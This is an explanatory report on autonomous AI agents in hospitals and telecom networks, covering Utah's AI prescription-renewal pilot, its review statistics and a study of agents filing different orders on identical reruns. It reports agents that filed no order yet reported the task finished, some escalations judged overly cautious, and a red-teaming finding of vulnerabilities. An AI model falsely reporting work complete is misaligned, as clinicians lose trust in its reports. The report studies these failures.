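# How autonomous agents fail in healthcare and network operations, and why the failures are hard to predict

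## Autonomous agents in hospitals and networks, and what it means to predict their failures

An autonomous agent is software that chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal without a person approving each one. Most current agents run on a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. While a chatbot only answers questions, an agent can look up a patient's blood result and then file a drug order, or notice a failing network link and reroute a town's internet traffic. Hospitals and telecommunications operators both use such agents, and in both fields a mistake can affect people who do not know the software exists.

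### The agent loop

An agent works in a cycle. It reads information from its surroundings, reasons about it, acts, and observes the result. It repeats the cycle until it reaches the goal or hands the job to a person.

Suppose a doctor asks an agent to check a patient's potassium and replace it if it is low. Potassium helps keep the heart's rhythm steady, and too much is as dangerous as too little. The agent requests the latest result and gets 3.1 millimoles per litre. The usual lower limit is 3.5, and the hospital's protocol for a result of 3.1 is 40 milliequivalents by mouth, so the agent orders that dose. It reads the confirmation that the order is on file, then books a blood test for the morning.

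In a network, the cycle might start with an alarm that a link between two routers is losing data. The agent reads the alarm and the error counters on both machines, concludes that the optical hardware is failing, and changes a setting so that traffic takes a longer path. Then it reads the counters again. If the longer path has now filled up, the agent has caused a new problem that it has to solve.

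Write actions, such as filing an order or changing a route, change something outside the agent, while looking up a result only reads data. Most of the harm comes through write actions, but an agent also does harm when it reads data it has no right to see. A trajectory is the full record of one run, including the agent's reasoning, its actions, the responses it received and its final answer.

Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Buyya (2026), in *Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, write the loop out formally. At step t the world is in a state Sₜ, of which the agent sees only a part, the observation Oₜ. It updates its memory Mₜ from the old memory, the new observation, its last piece of reasoning and the feedback from its last action. Reasoning Zₜ and action Aₜ then follow:

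Zₜ ~ P(Zₜ | Mₜ, Oₜ)

Aₜ ~ π(Aₜ | Zₜ, Mₜ)

The action moves the world to a new state Sₜ₊₁, and the cycle repeats. Because Oₜ is only part of Sₜ, the agent may order potassium without having seen the note about the patient's failing kidneys. The sign ~ means that the model draws its reasoning and its action from probability distributions, so the same patient can get a different order on another run. An early error stays in memory and feeds into every later step.

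NVIDIA's *How Telcos Build Autonomous Networks with Agentic AI* describes an agent as a "harness" around one or more models. The harness is a control program that takes in the goal, keeps the memory and selects which tools to use. A fault in the harness can make the agent fail even when the model is good.

### Health records and network controls

A hospital keeps its diagnoses, test results, prescriptions and notes in an electronic health record. Different companies build these systems, and software written for one does not necessarily work with another. FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources, pronounced "fire") is a published standard that gives programs a common way to access them. It divides the record into units called resources, such as an Observation for a laboratory result and a MedicationRequest for a drug order. The agent in the potassium example sends a web request for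 the latest potassium Observation and later sends back a new MedicationRequest. If the message is well formed and the agent has permission, the server will normally accept it, whether or not the dose suits the patient.

The closest telecommunications equivalent to a hospital ward is the network operations centre, the control room where an operator monitors and adjusts its network. *Level 4 industry blueprint* (2024), a guide from TM Forum, an association of operators and their suppliers, defines the centre's work as every production task that needs no site visit, from analysis and prediction to decisions and remote repairs. Much of this work involves configuration, the settings that determine how each router, antenna and server behaves. TM Forum's later survey report, *How telcos worldwide are implementing AN* (autonomous networks), attributes the overwhelming majority of outages to human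 error during changes, which is a large part of the case for automating such changes.

Engineers distinguish the data plane, which carries users' traffic, from the control plane, which determines where the traffic should go and sends instructions to the machines. Cloud companies also use "control plane" for the software that creates, changes and removes customers' servers and databases. One control-plane instruction can reach thousands of machines, so a small error there can cause a large outage. The Domain Name System (DNS) translates names, such as a website's, into numerical addresses. A working server can be unreachable if its DNS record is missing, because programs can't find it by name.

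### How far deployment has gone

TM Forum's common scale for telecommunications grades a network's autonomy from Level 0 to Level 5 according to whether people or systems do each part of the work.

| Part of the work | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carrying out changes | people | shared | system | system | system | system |
| Noticing what is happening | people | shared | shared | system | system | system |
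| Analysing it | people | people | shared | shared | system | system |
| Deciding what to do | people | people | people | shared | system | system |
| Setting the goal | people | people | people | people | shared | system |

The scale measures delegation. A high level is no evidence that the system decides well.

Level 4 usually describes one job in one part of a network, rather than the whole network. *Level 4 autonomous networks explained* (Telecoms Tech News, 2026) points out that assessors score each defined job separately. Australia's NBN Co, working with the equipment maker Ericsson, earned a Level 4 validation in June 2026 for dealing with atmospheric ducting, a weather condition that bends radio signals and degrades wireless broadband. An AI agent predicts the degradation, isolates the cause and carries out a fix, which it can also roll back, "without human intervention in the standard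 operational flow". By June, TM Forum had awarded 40 such validations to 17 operators. But most operators are between Levels 2 and 3 overall, and only 21% of respondents to a TM Forum survey put their company at Level 3 or above. Some people in the industry dislike the job-by-job usage, and a critic in Fierce Network's *How automated are operator networks today* argued that automating one function is not Level 4 at all.

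Deutsche Telekom's RAN Guardian is an agent system that changes a live radio access network (RAN), the antennas and associated equipment that connect phones. According to the company, one agent searches public sources, including social media, for upcoming events in Germany and estimates their size and location. Another checks whether nearby antennas can carry the crowd's traffic and recommends measures. A third carries out the measures, for example by adjusting configurations, and documents the result.

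The system went live in November 2025. According to Deutsche Telekom, it triggered more than 100 corrective actions by itself at Christmas markets in its first month. For the Carnival season of February 2026, it checked 611 mobile sites around about 130 large events and adjusted the five that reached peak load. The company's figures for the time saved vary. In the launch announcement, the reduction was from about an hour to a few minutes, while Deutsche Telekom (2026) told investors in October of a reduction from several hours to about one minute; these may well be different tasks. Neither the launch announcement nor the Carnival figures include the most useful number, a count of adjustments that were wrong or that staff had to undo.

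Deutsche Telekom is willing to let its agents decide most actions, with a human team reviewing what they do, according to TelecomTV's *Deutsche Telekom outlines rapid progress towards being AI native*. *Deutsche Telekom expands agentic AI from RAN to network-wide automation* (Tomás, 2026) reported that the company is keeping human approval for critical changes even as it extends the agents across the network. Elsewhere, agents mostly analyse data, identify faults and recommend repairs. In November 2026, TelecomTV's *Autonomous networks are one thing* still described execution without people as a longer-term ambition, and most respondents to TM Forum's survey of 125 people at 80 companies were only planning to bring agents into network operations.

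The evidence from healthcare is harder to interpret. *Health care's emerging risk* (Bettelheim, 2026), an article on the news site Axios, reported a survey of 250 health security and AI strategy officials. It found that 28% of health organisations had agents in production and another 44% were piloting or testing them. Some 72% of leaders said that AI tools or agents were going into use without formal approval from the IT department. Imprivata, which commissioned the survey, sells digital security and so has an interest in such numbers looking alarming.

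In contrast, a study led from Stanford University concluded that healthcare agents work under "near-total human oversight" and that fully autonomous systems do not exist in clinical settings. For *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now*, Aránguiz Dias, Jafari and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 developers, clinicians and other specialists in the United States between August and December 2025. One interviewee called current systems "0% autonomous". The successful uses participants named were mostly paperwork: clinical notes, billing, scheduling, and requests for insurers' approval.

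Both accounts can be roughly right. A hospital with a single billing agent counts as having agents in production, and Aránguiz Dias and colleagues found that their interviewees disagreed about what "agentic" means. The interviews also ended most of a year before Axios reported the survey, a long time in this field. Twenty interviews cannot establish that no autonomous system exists anywhere, and Utah's agent for renewing prescriptions directly challenges that claim. If the 72% figure is even half right, it is also a problem for the Stanford conclusion, because nobody can properly oversee an agent that the hospital does not know it has.

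### How often, in what way, and on which case

A hospital about to switch on an ordering agent might want to know how many of the agent's orders will be wrong next month, what the wrong orders will look like, or when the agent is about to make an error with a particular patient. All three are called prediction, but evidence that settles one can leave the others unresolved.

Most tests yield an average, such as 95% of tasks correct. This average is a sound estimate of how often the agent will fail only if the test tasks resemble the real ones. An imaging researcher interviewed by Aránguiz Dias and colleagues complained that public test sets are hand-picked and leave out the outliers, so that in real practice the result is "a disaster". Averages for separate agents also may not hold once the agents are combined. Their paper cites research in which medical agents that rarely invented facts when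 used alone did so at rates approaching 14% once combined in a pipeline.

Even a perfectly accurate average score doesn't show an agent's failure modes, the distinct ways in which it goes wrong. Suppose two agents each get 950 of 1,000 drug orders right. In its 50 failures, the first agent always stops and asks for a pharmacist. The second does the same in 40 of its failures, but in the other 10 it orders ten times the correct dose. Their scores are identical, but a hospital would not consider them equivalent. Aránguiz Dias and colleagues describe a real example, a test of web agents that gives zero both to an agent that declines to answer and to one that leaks the user's credit card details.

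Knowing the failure mode helps a hospital build a safeguard, such as a hard limit on doses, but it does not tell anyone which order to check. Let pᵢ be the probability that the agent fails on patient i. The average failure rate is the mean of all the pᵢ. A mean of 5% can describe anything from an agent that always fails on 50 patients in 1,000 and never on the rest to one that has a 5% chance of failing on every patient. Running either agent once on all 1,000 cases gives about 50 failures.

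A same-input rerun, which repeats an identical task and compares the results, distinguishes the two situations. If the runs are independent, the expected share of patients on whom the agent fails twice is the mean of pᵢ², or 50 patients in the first situation and between two and three in the second. The first agent fails on a group of patients that someone could identify and exclude, while the second has no such group, so the best available forecast for any patient is a 5% chance of failure. Actual agents probably fall somewhere between. A medical professor told Aránguiz Dias and colleagues that a system of several agents, when asked which clinical trials a given patient could join, sometimes found four and sometimes none.

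Reruns are also limited because they identify risky cases only among those already tested. To forecast failure for a new patient, we need a visible feature that the risky cases share, such as kidney disease. The phrase "standard operational flow" in NBN Co's validation is an attempt at this kind of forecast, because it specifies in advance the situations the agent is supposed to handle. Its usefulness depends on whether anyone can tell, at the time, that a situation is not standard.

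Some of the cases in the following sections come from real use and others from experiments. Language-model agents were involved in Utah's prescription renewals and in the intrusion into Australia's Medicare portal. Experiments are less realistic, but they let researchers repeat the same task many times or plant an error and see who notices. One of the two outages at Amazon Web Services involved conventional automation with no language model. It is included because the failure came from the interaction between programs, and agents that share a network or a patient record will also interact. The cases are not a random sample, because companies and authorities can disclose only the failures that somebody noticed. They are good evidence of how agents fail, but they can't reliably show how often it happens.

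## Utah's AI agent for renewing prescriptions

Since around the start of 2026, Doctronic, a company that runs an online health assistant, has also operated an agent that renews prescriptions for people in Utah. A patient pays $4 and answers questions, and the agent decides whether the patient should continue the medicine. In *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026), the Utah Department of Commerce called the pilot the first state-approved programme in the country to let an AI system legally take part in such decisions.

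The agent has no medical licence, so the usual rules would forbid it from renewing prescriptions. Utah allows it to do so through a regulatory mitigation agreement, in which the state promises not to enforce particular rules against one company for a limited time. The contract, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), has signatures dated October 2025. It runs for 12 months and can be extended once, by up to a year. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) described the pilot as still running on December 1, so the state has presumably extended the agreement.

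No serious injury has come to light. The pilot is useful for studying how well failures can be predicted because Utah has published the contract, early results and much of its own reasoning, so outsiders can compare what the state and the company measured with what they needed to know before giving the agent more freedom.

### How the agent handles a request

Under the agreement, a patient proves their identity through an outside service, then photographs an old prescription label or the pill bottle. Software reads the drug and dose from the picture and checks that the name matches. Next, the system queries Surescripts, a national network for electronic prescriptions and pharmacy records. If Surescripts has a newer prescription with a different dose, the case goes to a physician.

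The agent then interviews the patient. It confirms how the patient takes the drug, what condition it treats and whether it is working. It asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies, symptoms and recent changes in health, and whether the patient has had the blood tests the drug requires. It compares the answers with clinical guidelines, then either renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days or escalates the case to a physician.

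The system's write action is to send the pharmacy a prescription labeled as AI-generated. A pharmacist with doubts can refer the prescription to a Doctronic physician, and patients can ask for a human at any point. An LLM judge, a language model that assesses another model's output, reviews every conversation. The agent may not start a new drug or change a dose.

The list attached to the agreement has 192 entries, although some news reports give 190 or 191. It includes blood pressure tablets, antidepressants, birth control and blood thinners. It excludes injectable drugs, short courses of antibiotics, and controlled substances, which the law restricts because people may abuse them.

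### The three phases of review

In phase one, a physician licensed in Utah reviews every renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. In phase two, the agent sends renewals itself and physicians review all of them afterwards. In phase three, they review 5 to 10% of renewals each month and analyse the escalated cases every quarter.

Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, Medical Economics (2026) and Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) all say that phase one covers 250 reviews in each class of drug. The signed agreement instead sets phase one at the first 250 patients in total and phase two at the next 1,000, and does not mention drug classes. The director of the state's AI office can amend the plan in writing, and Doctronic may have adopted a stricter rule of its own.

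The list sorts the drugs into nine classes, so a rule of 250 reviews per class would require 2,250 reviews before the agent was free to act in all of them. Under the signed version, phase one averages little more than one patient per drug on the list, so many of the less common drugs could pass through it without any review.

The agreement also sets no numerical pass thresholds for the measures it names for each phase, such as how often physicians agree with the agent. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) says that Doctronic must demonstrate "consistent safety" before phase two starts, but officials decide what counts as consistent.

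Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* found the pilot still in phase one after seven months, with a doctor required to approve every renewal. Utah had authorised an autonomous agent in principle but hadn't yet let it act alone. This makes the pilot a weaker counterexample than it first appears to the Stanford-led finding that no fully autonomous system exists in clinical settings. Fierce Healthcare also describes a phase two in which the company checks only 10% of cases. If that is now the plan, it is much looser than the full review of 1,000 patients in the agreement.

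### The evidence before launch

Doctronic's main evidence was a study of 500 urgent-care telehealth visits, which both of its founders co-wrote. The study compared the system's conclusions with those of the clinicians who had handled the visits. According to the company's proposal in the agreement, the leading diagnosis matched in 81% of cases and the treatment plan in 99.2% (496 of 500), and the system invented no clinical facts. Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) reports that these data convinced the founders that the system could renew prescriptions safely and impressed Utah's Department of Commerce.

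If the diagnoses differed in 19% of cases and the treatment plans in only 0.8%, the plans matched in at least 18% of cases despite different diagnoses. That is believable for urgent care, where a cough may get the same treatment whichever virus caused it. But it also means agreement on treatment was fairly easy to reach, so the 99.2% figure is weak evidence of good judgement on harder questions.

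Renewing a prescription differs from urgent care, where the patient has a new complaint and can usually describe it. A renewal patient may have taken the drug for years, and the danger is often something the patient can't feel, such as a slow loss of kidney function. Such a patient can answer every question honestly and still appear well.

Overall agreement with physicians is also a poor measure of how well an agent handles renewals, because most renewals are appropriate. If physicians would approve 95 of every 100 requests, a program that approved everything would agree with them 95% of the time but miss every patient who should have stopped taking the drug. Utah needed to know how often the agent approves a drug that it should have questioned, and the urgent-care study contains almost no information about that. A trial on past renewal requests, including ones that physicians had refused,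 would have given a much better estimate.

### The first five months

In May 2026, Utah published results for the pilot's first five months. The agent recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the first physician to review a recommended renewal agreed in 91% of cases and wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, in the rest. Either the first or a second physician agreed in 97% of cases. Reviewers judged 69% of the escalations appropriate and 31% overly cautious.

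Doctronic's own physicians did this review. Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small but doesn't give its size. The table converts the percentages into counts per 1,000 cases.

| Outcome | Per 1,000 cases |
|---|---|
| Agent recommended renewal | 720 |
| First reviewer agreed | 655 |
| First reviewer objected, second agreed | 43 |
| Neither reviewer agreed | 22 |
| Agent escalated to a physician | 280 |
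| Reviewer judged the escalation appropriate | 193 |
| Reviewer judged it overly cautious | 87 |

The 97% figure depends on a generous counting rule. A second physician reviewed only the renewals that the first had questioned, which could raise the agreement rate above 91% but never lower it. In 6% of all renewals, the first physician objected and the second approved. If a second physician had also reviewed the renewals that the first approved, and the two physicians were interchangeable, we would expect objections from the second physician alone in about 6% of all renewals too. Both physicians would then approve only about 85% of the agent's renewals.

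Under the same assumption, two physicians would agree with each other about 88% of the time, both approving in 85% of cases and both objecting in 3%. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the state's Medical Licensing Board, reports that reviewers agree with the agent as often as with one another. This seems plausible, since 88% is close to the agent's 91%. It counts in the agent's favour because it suggests that much of the disagreement comes from ordinary differences between doctors.

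However, the physicians judged each renewal on the information the agent had gathered, so their agreement with the agent is only as reliable as that information. If the agent never learned that a patient's kidneys were failing, the physician would probably not learn it either. Both would then approve the renewal, and the case would count as a success.

Marginal Revolution's *Doc in a Box* (2026), a post on an economics blog, judged the first review "very reasonable" and quoted the state's view that overcaution suits a new system. But Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can tune the system to approve more medicines. Tuning would be meant to shrink the group of 87 in the table, but it could also enlarge the group of 22. Because it would change the agent, the earlier reviews would be weaker evidence about the new version.

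After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reported on its pilot page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, that none of the disagreements had rated above "minor-to-moderate risk" in Doctronic's analyses. The office also said that nobody had reported a serious safety incident.

In October, the public radio station KUER published later data that the Utah Investigative Journalism Project had obtained. According to Nonalgorithmic's account of the data, the service received 2,317 requests from January to September, and the agent completed fewer than 600, or about a quarter, far below the 72% in the May results. Many requests may end before the agent makes a decision, for instance because the photograph is unreadable or the drug is not on the list, but the figures don't show whether this explains the difference.

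In 13 of the renewals under review, both physicians disagreed with the agent and flagged a safety concern. If the reviewed renewals are the same 600 or so, the rate is just over 2%, close to the 3% from the first five months. Doctronic says it knows of no patients harmed. The state has begun checking the data itself, with 10 volunteer clinicians.

### What 250 clean reviews can establish

Suppose that phase one had gone perfectly, with no serious error among 250 reviewed cases. Let p be the true probability of a serious error in any one case. If the cases are independent, the probability of seeing no errors in n cases is

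(1 − p)ⁿ

Statisticians usually take as the upper limit the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%. Any higher error rate would produce such a clean record less than one time in 20. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 and solving gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

This approximation, known as the rule of three, works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. For 250 cases, the limit is 3/250, or 1.2%, at 95% confidence.

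Phase one's 250 cases without a serious error can't rule out an error rate of 1.2%, which would mean 1,200 serious errors in 100,000 renewals. The true rate could be far lower, or even zero. But if it were 0.5%, or 500 serious errors in 100,000, phase one would still have none about 29% of the time.

If phase two had no serious errors, the total would reach 1,250 cases and the upper limit on the error rate would fall to 0.24%, or 240 serious errors per 100,000 renewals. To show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, physicians would need to review about 30,000 cases without finding a serious error.

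Rare errors would take a long time to find in phase three. If a service handled 10,000 renewals a month and made one serious error a month, physicians checking 10% of renewals would take 10 months on average to come across one. At 5%, they would take 20 months. Reports from patients and pharmacists might reveal an error sooner, though a patient whose health declines slowly may never connect the decline with the renewal.

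These limits also hold only if reviewers recognise every serious error they see, and reviewers miss some. If they catch only half, the limit for 250 clean cases doubles to 2.4%.

The calculation also uses a single error rate for all drugs. Five of the 192 drugs are in the class that prevents blood clots. If requests were spread evenly over the list, six or seven of the first 250 patients would be taking one of them. Even seven cases without a serious error would be compatible with a serious error rate of 35% in that class. Actual demand is uneven, but a low overall error rate could still hide a high rate in one group of drugs.

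### Deliberate misuse

The physicians' reviews covered ordinary requests, so they provide little information about how the agent responds when someone tries to deceive it. Mindgard, a company that tests the security of AI systems, investigated this by deliberately trying to make Doctronic's system misbehave, a practice called red-teaming.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy acknowledged on its pilot page that a red-teaming report had identified "potential vulnerabilities under adversarial usage". It replied that the pilot's safeguards make harm to typical users much less likely, and that hard stops prevent unauthorised dispensing of controlled substances.

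This reply is partly reasonable. A fixed list of permitted drugs, a check against pharmacy records and a physician's approval can all block a bad renewal even after someone has manipulated the model into accepting it. But red-teaming looks for ways the system can fail, not for the average likelihood of harm to typical users. A patient who wants a particular drug has a reason to search for a weakness and can share it with others. In addition, phase two removes the physician's approval.

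### The Medical Licensing Board's objection

On April 20, 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) recommended suspending the pilot immediately, in a letter signed by 11 of its 14 members. They wrote that they had learned of the agreement only after the system went live, although the contract provides for Doctronic to share its benchmark results with the board. They argued that each refill requires a new clinical judgement about dose, side effects, interactions and whether the drug still works, and that patients who skip this may stay on poor treatment for years.

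At a meeting in March, the chair, Alan Smith, had said he feared that nothing would happen "until we have some deaths", according to KUER's *Utah dismisses medical board call to halt its pioneering AI prescription program* (2026).

The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce replied that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and prompted many changes to it. It mainly argued that the programme already met the standard of care because a physician was reviewing every decision.

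That answers the objection only for phase one. The American College of Physicians (ACP) was concerned about an AI system approving renewals without a doctor looking at them at the time; it did not object to physician review. The state and its critics could therefore agree that the pilot was safe in April and still disagree about what the results would justify. Relations have since improved, and the state's AI office has set up a joint working group with the board.

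### What the agent cannot see

The agent works from the patient's answers and Surescripts records of what pharmacies have dispensed. The agreement does not require it to consult the patient's electronic health record. Researchers quoted by Nonalgorithmic wrote in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in August 2026 that public materials did not show that the system had access to laboratory results or physicians' notes. They added that rules cannot escalate a case based on data the system does not receive.

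Suppose a patient takes metformin for diabetes. The kidneys clear this drug, so doctors check kidney function before continuing it. A hospital test last month showed a sharp decline in kidney function, but nobody has explained the result to the patient. The patient feels fine, and the bottle, the name and the pharmacy record all match, so the agent has no reason to escalate, however well it reasons.

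The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy examined this problem in its *Policy Memorandum* of May 2026. It accepted that a full medical record contains information that pharmacy data lack, including laboratory trends, blood pressure readings, new diagnoses and hospital discharge notes. A note may show that a doctor stopped a drug that still appears active in the pharmacy's data.

The office then argued that ordinary practice is often no better informed. Doctors approve refills from long queues with little individual review, telehealth companies renew drugs for patients they have never met, and Utah pharmacists can give an emergency refill without asking the prescriber. But the office conceded that those settings often have compensating information, such as a physical examination or a face-to-face conversation, and that missing records matter most in chronic illness, which is what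 Doctronic's agent handles. Drug Topics (2026) gives the example of a patient renewing lisinopril, whose blood pressure the pharmacist can measure but the agent cannot.

The office considered three policies. The strictest would allow a renewal only if Doctronic could retrieve the patient's record or the patient accepted a free telehealth appointment. That policy could exclude some of the people the pilot is meant to help, since by one estimate 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider. The second would require Doctronic to recommend one of those options and to record the reason if the patient declined. The third would change nothing. The office recommended the second.

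According to the memorandum, mandatory access to records would add little safety, largely because the drug list already excludes drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. But metformin is on the list, and the memorandum itself cites it as a drug for which kidney tests are relevant. Levothyroxine, for the thyroid, and sacubitril-valsartan, for heart failure, are also on the list, and according to Nonalgorithmic, both need blood tests for safe use.

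The memorandum's safeguards are sensible, but they also undercut the claim that the remaining drugs can be renewed without laboratory data. For three drugs that prevent clots (apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel), the memorandum proposes that Doctronic have current laboratory values on file before releasing a refill. It also proposes questions about bleeding and a physician visit at about 90 days. For chlorthalidone, a diuretic, it asks for a blood test within 30 days of the first refill.

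The office also proposed removing flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats but can cause dangerous ones. Flecainide had stayed on the list after clinicians reviewed it before launch. Members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards then raised concerns about this and other types of drug. They could identify the hazard by reading the list, while the 250 patients, spread over 192 drugs, might not have included anyone who took flecainide. The state's slides record one removal, but HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) reports two.

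### The October 2026 expansion

On October 5, Utah announced three more clinical pilots and agreements with two large health systems, Intermountain Health and University of Utah Health. KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026) reports that third-party evaluators will help with oversight. This addresses one of the main weaknesses of the five-month data, which came from the company's own doctors. But the outside evaluators will miss the same things the agent misses unless they can see patients' full records.

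Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) describes the three pilots. August AI will refill existing prescriptions for stable adults, using the same pharmacy network as Doctronic and screening for drug interactions and suicidality. Expect Fitness will draft pelvic-floor exercise plans. Nolla Health's system goes further than Doctronic by choosing new treatments for mild to moderate acne instead of continuing a doctor's prescription.

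HealthDay reports that a physician chosen by the Medical Licensing Board will oversee the reviews of Nolla's prescriptions. Nolla's stages resemble Doctronic's but involve fewer patients. The last two rows of the table apply the rule of three.

| | Doctronic | Nolla |
|---|---|---|
| Physician reviews before sending | first 250 patients | first 100 patients |
| Physician reviews after sending | next 1,000 patients | next 400 patients |
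| Monthly sample after that | 5–10% | at least 10% |
| Upper limit on serious errors if the first stage is clean | 1.2% | 3% |
| Upper limit if both stages are clean | 0.24% | 0.6% |

Nolla has weaker limits but a much narrower task. It may prescribe only eight medicines, all applied to the skin, and their most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling. Its first stage averages more than 12 patients per medicine, compared with just over one for Doctronic.

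A draft state law of November 24 would set a stricter standard for human review. As Nonalgorithmic explains, a review would count as "meaningful" only if a licensed clinician evaluated the specific output before it reached the patient and had the authority to reject it. Checking only a sample, checking afterwards, or having a clinician review with too little information to judge would not count. By that definition, phases two and three of the Doctronic pilot contain no meaningful review, and phase one might fail too when the decisive fact is in a record that the physician can't see. The draft would still allow such systems, but only under an agreement like Doctronic's.

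## Clinical agents that file different orders for the same patient

Utah's reviewers judged one decision for each renewal request, so we can't tell from their figures whether the agent would decide the same way if given the same request again. Researchers can test this by giving an agent the same task repeatedly in a simulated hospital record. In one experiment, a small language model attempted 50 tasks five times each. On every task where it ordered anything, its orders differed between runs.

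### MedAgentBench

The experiment used MedAgentBench, a benchmark from Stanford University that tests agents working in health records. It has 300 tasks in ten families. Some only require the agent to look up information in the record, while others require it to enter a measurement, order a drug or refer the patient to a specialist.

The agent communicates with a FHIR server by writing web requests. It uses GET requests to read data and POST requests to ask the server to add a record, such as a MedicationRequest. The agent must finish within eight rounds, and a grading program then marks the task as passed or failed.

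MedAgentBench gives the agent one attempt at each task and scores it by pass@1, the share of tasks it passes. The benchmark's creators chose a single attempt because one wrong action can have serious consequences. Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues argue in *Same Patient, Different Order* (2026) that this risk is a reason to run each task several times, since a single attempt can't show whether a wrong action would recur.

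Scores have risen quickly. The best model in the original study, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, passed about 70% of the tasks. In *MedAgentBench v2*, Chen, Postelnik and colleagues reached 91% with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 by improving the harness, and 98% after giving the agent notes on its earlier failures. Companies also use the benchmark in marketing. Anthropic's *Advancing Claude in healthcare and the life sciences* (2026) cites it to present Claude Opus 4.5 as a major step forward for medical work.

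### Five identical runs of each task

Bellibatlu and colleagues reran identical inputs from the five task families that can involve a write action. In two families, the agent must always write something, a blood pressure reading in one and a referral in the other. The other three require an order only under certain conditions: magnesium if the last level is recent and low, potassium and a follow-up test if potassium is low, and a repeat blood test if the last result is more than a year old.

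The researchers took the first ten tasks from each family and ran each task five times with each of two models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, at each of two temperatures, for a total of 1,000 runs. Both models are small, with about 4 and 8 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). They also quantised the models, rounding the parameters to four bits each to save memory. A hospital could run such models on its own hardware without sending patient data to an outside company.

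Temperature controls how much chance enters a model's output. A language model writes one token, a word or part of a word, at a time. It gives each candidate token i a score zᵢ and picks it with probability

P(i) = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

where T is the temperature. Suppose there are two candidates and the better one's score is higher by 1. At a temperature of 0.7, the model picks the other one about 19% of the time. At 0.05 it does so about twice in a billion choices, which is why the researchers call that setting near-greedy. A fully greedy model always takes the top candidate.

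The researchers then compared the orders from the five runs of each task. They count every write request as an order, even one that only records a blood pressure. Four of their measures concern the orders themselves:

- Order-set divergence means that at least two runs filed different sets of orders. The comparison covers the whole content of each order and the address it went to, and filing nothing counts as a difference.
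- An omission split means that the agent filed an order in at least one run and none in at least one other.
- Endpoint divergence means that the agent sent its orders to different addresses on the server (endpoints) in different runs.
- Clinical-content divergence means that two runs both filed orders but with a different medical code, recorded value, drug or dose. Timestamps and the descriptive labels beside the codes don't count.

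The researchers calculated these rates only over "ordering groups", the tasks on which the agent filed an order in at least one of its five runs, because an agent's orders can't vary on a task where it never files one.

| | Qwen, 0.05 | Qwen, 0.7 | Llama, 0.05 | Llama, 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordering groups, out of 50 tasks | 20 | 20 | 21 | 43 |
| Order-set divergence | 3 | 10 | 11 | 43 |
| Omission split | 0 | 4 | 1 | 26 |
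| Endpoint divergence | 3 | 8 | 8 | 12 |
| Clinical-content divergence | 0 | 0 | 0 | 28 |
| Pairs of runs with different orders | 8% | 29% | 33% | 78% |
| Average pass rate, all 50 tasks | 31% | 30% | 22% | 18% |

Llama at 0.7 varied its orders in all 43 ordering groups. In 26 groups, it placed an order in some runs but not others, and in 28 it changed a coded value, a dose or the analyte (the substance a test measures). In one task, it entered the same blood pressure in three ways. One run recorded "118/77" under the code for systolic pressure, the higher number. Another put 118 under the code for diastolic pressure, the lower number. Only the third run used the right code for its value, entering 77 as the diastolic pressure. In a magnesium task, one run ordered a gram of the drug and another filed an Observation, the entry type used for test results.

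The 26 omission splits contain 72 runs without an order. In 61 of these, the agent reported that it had finished, so nothing in the run signalled that an order might be missing. Some of the 72 may have been correct, because in the conditional families the right action is sometimes to order nothing, and the researchers did not separate these from real omissions. But the patient's data were identical in all five runs of each split, so at least one of the two outcomes, ordering or not ordering, was wrong.

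For 22 of the 43 groups, the benchmark reported a failure in all five runs even though the orders differed. The agent failed in different ways on those tasks, but its behavior would look consistent to anyone reading only the scores. A program that rejects mismatched codes might prevent one of those failures, but it can't prevent a failure in which the agent files no order.

The study found almost no sign of agents succeeding in different ways. Two groups passed all five times with different orders, but the orders differed only in the label on the same procedure code. Bellibatlu and colleagues acknowledge that testing whether agents also succeed inconsistently would require stronger models.

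### Lower temperature and higher precision

Divergence was lower at the near-greedy setting. For Llama, this is partly because it placed orders on only 21 tasks at that setting, compared with 43 at temperature 0.7. But divergence also fell on the 20 tasks where Llama placed orders at both temperatures. Its orders varied on all 20 at 0.7 and on 10 at the near-greedy setting.

The second-to-last row of the table, which gives the share of pairs of runs that differ, is the fairest for comparing studies because the number of runs doesn't bias it. Five runs make ten pairs, and if one run differs from four matching ones, four of the ten pairs disagree. The chance of seeing at least one difference grows with the number of runs, so a count of cases with any difference will usually be higher from five runs than from three.

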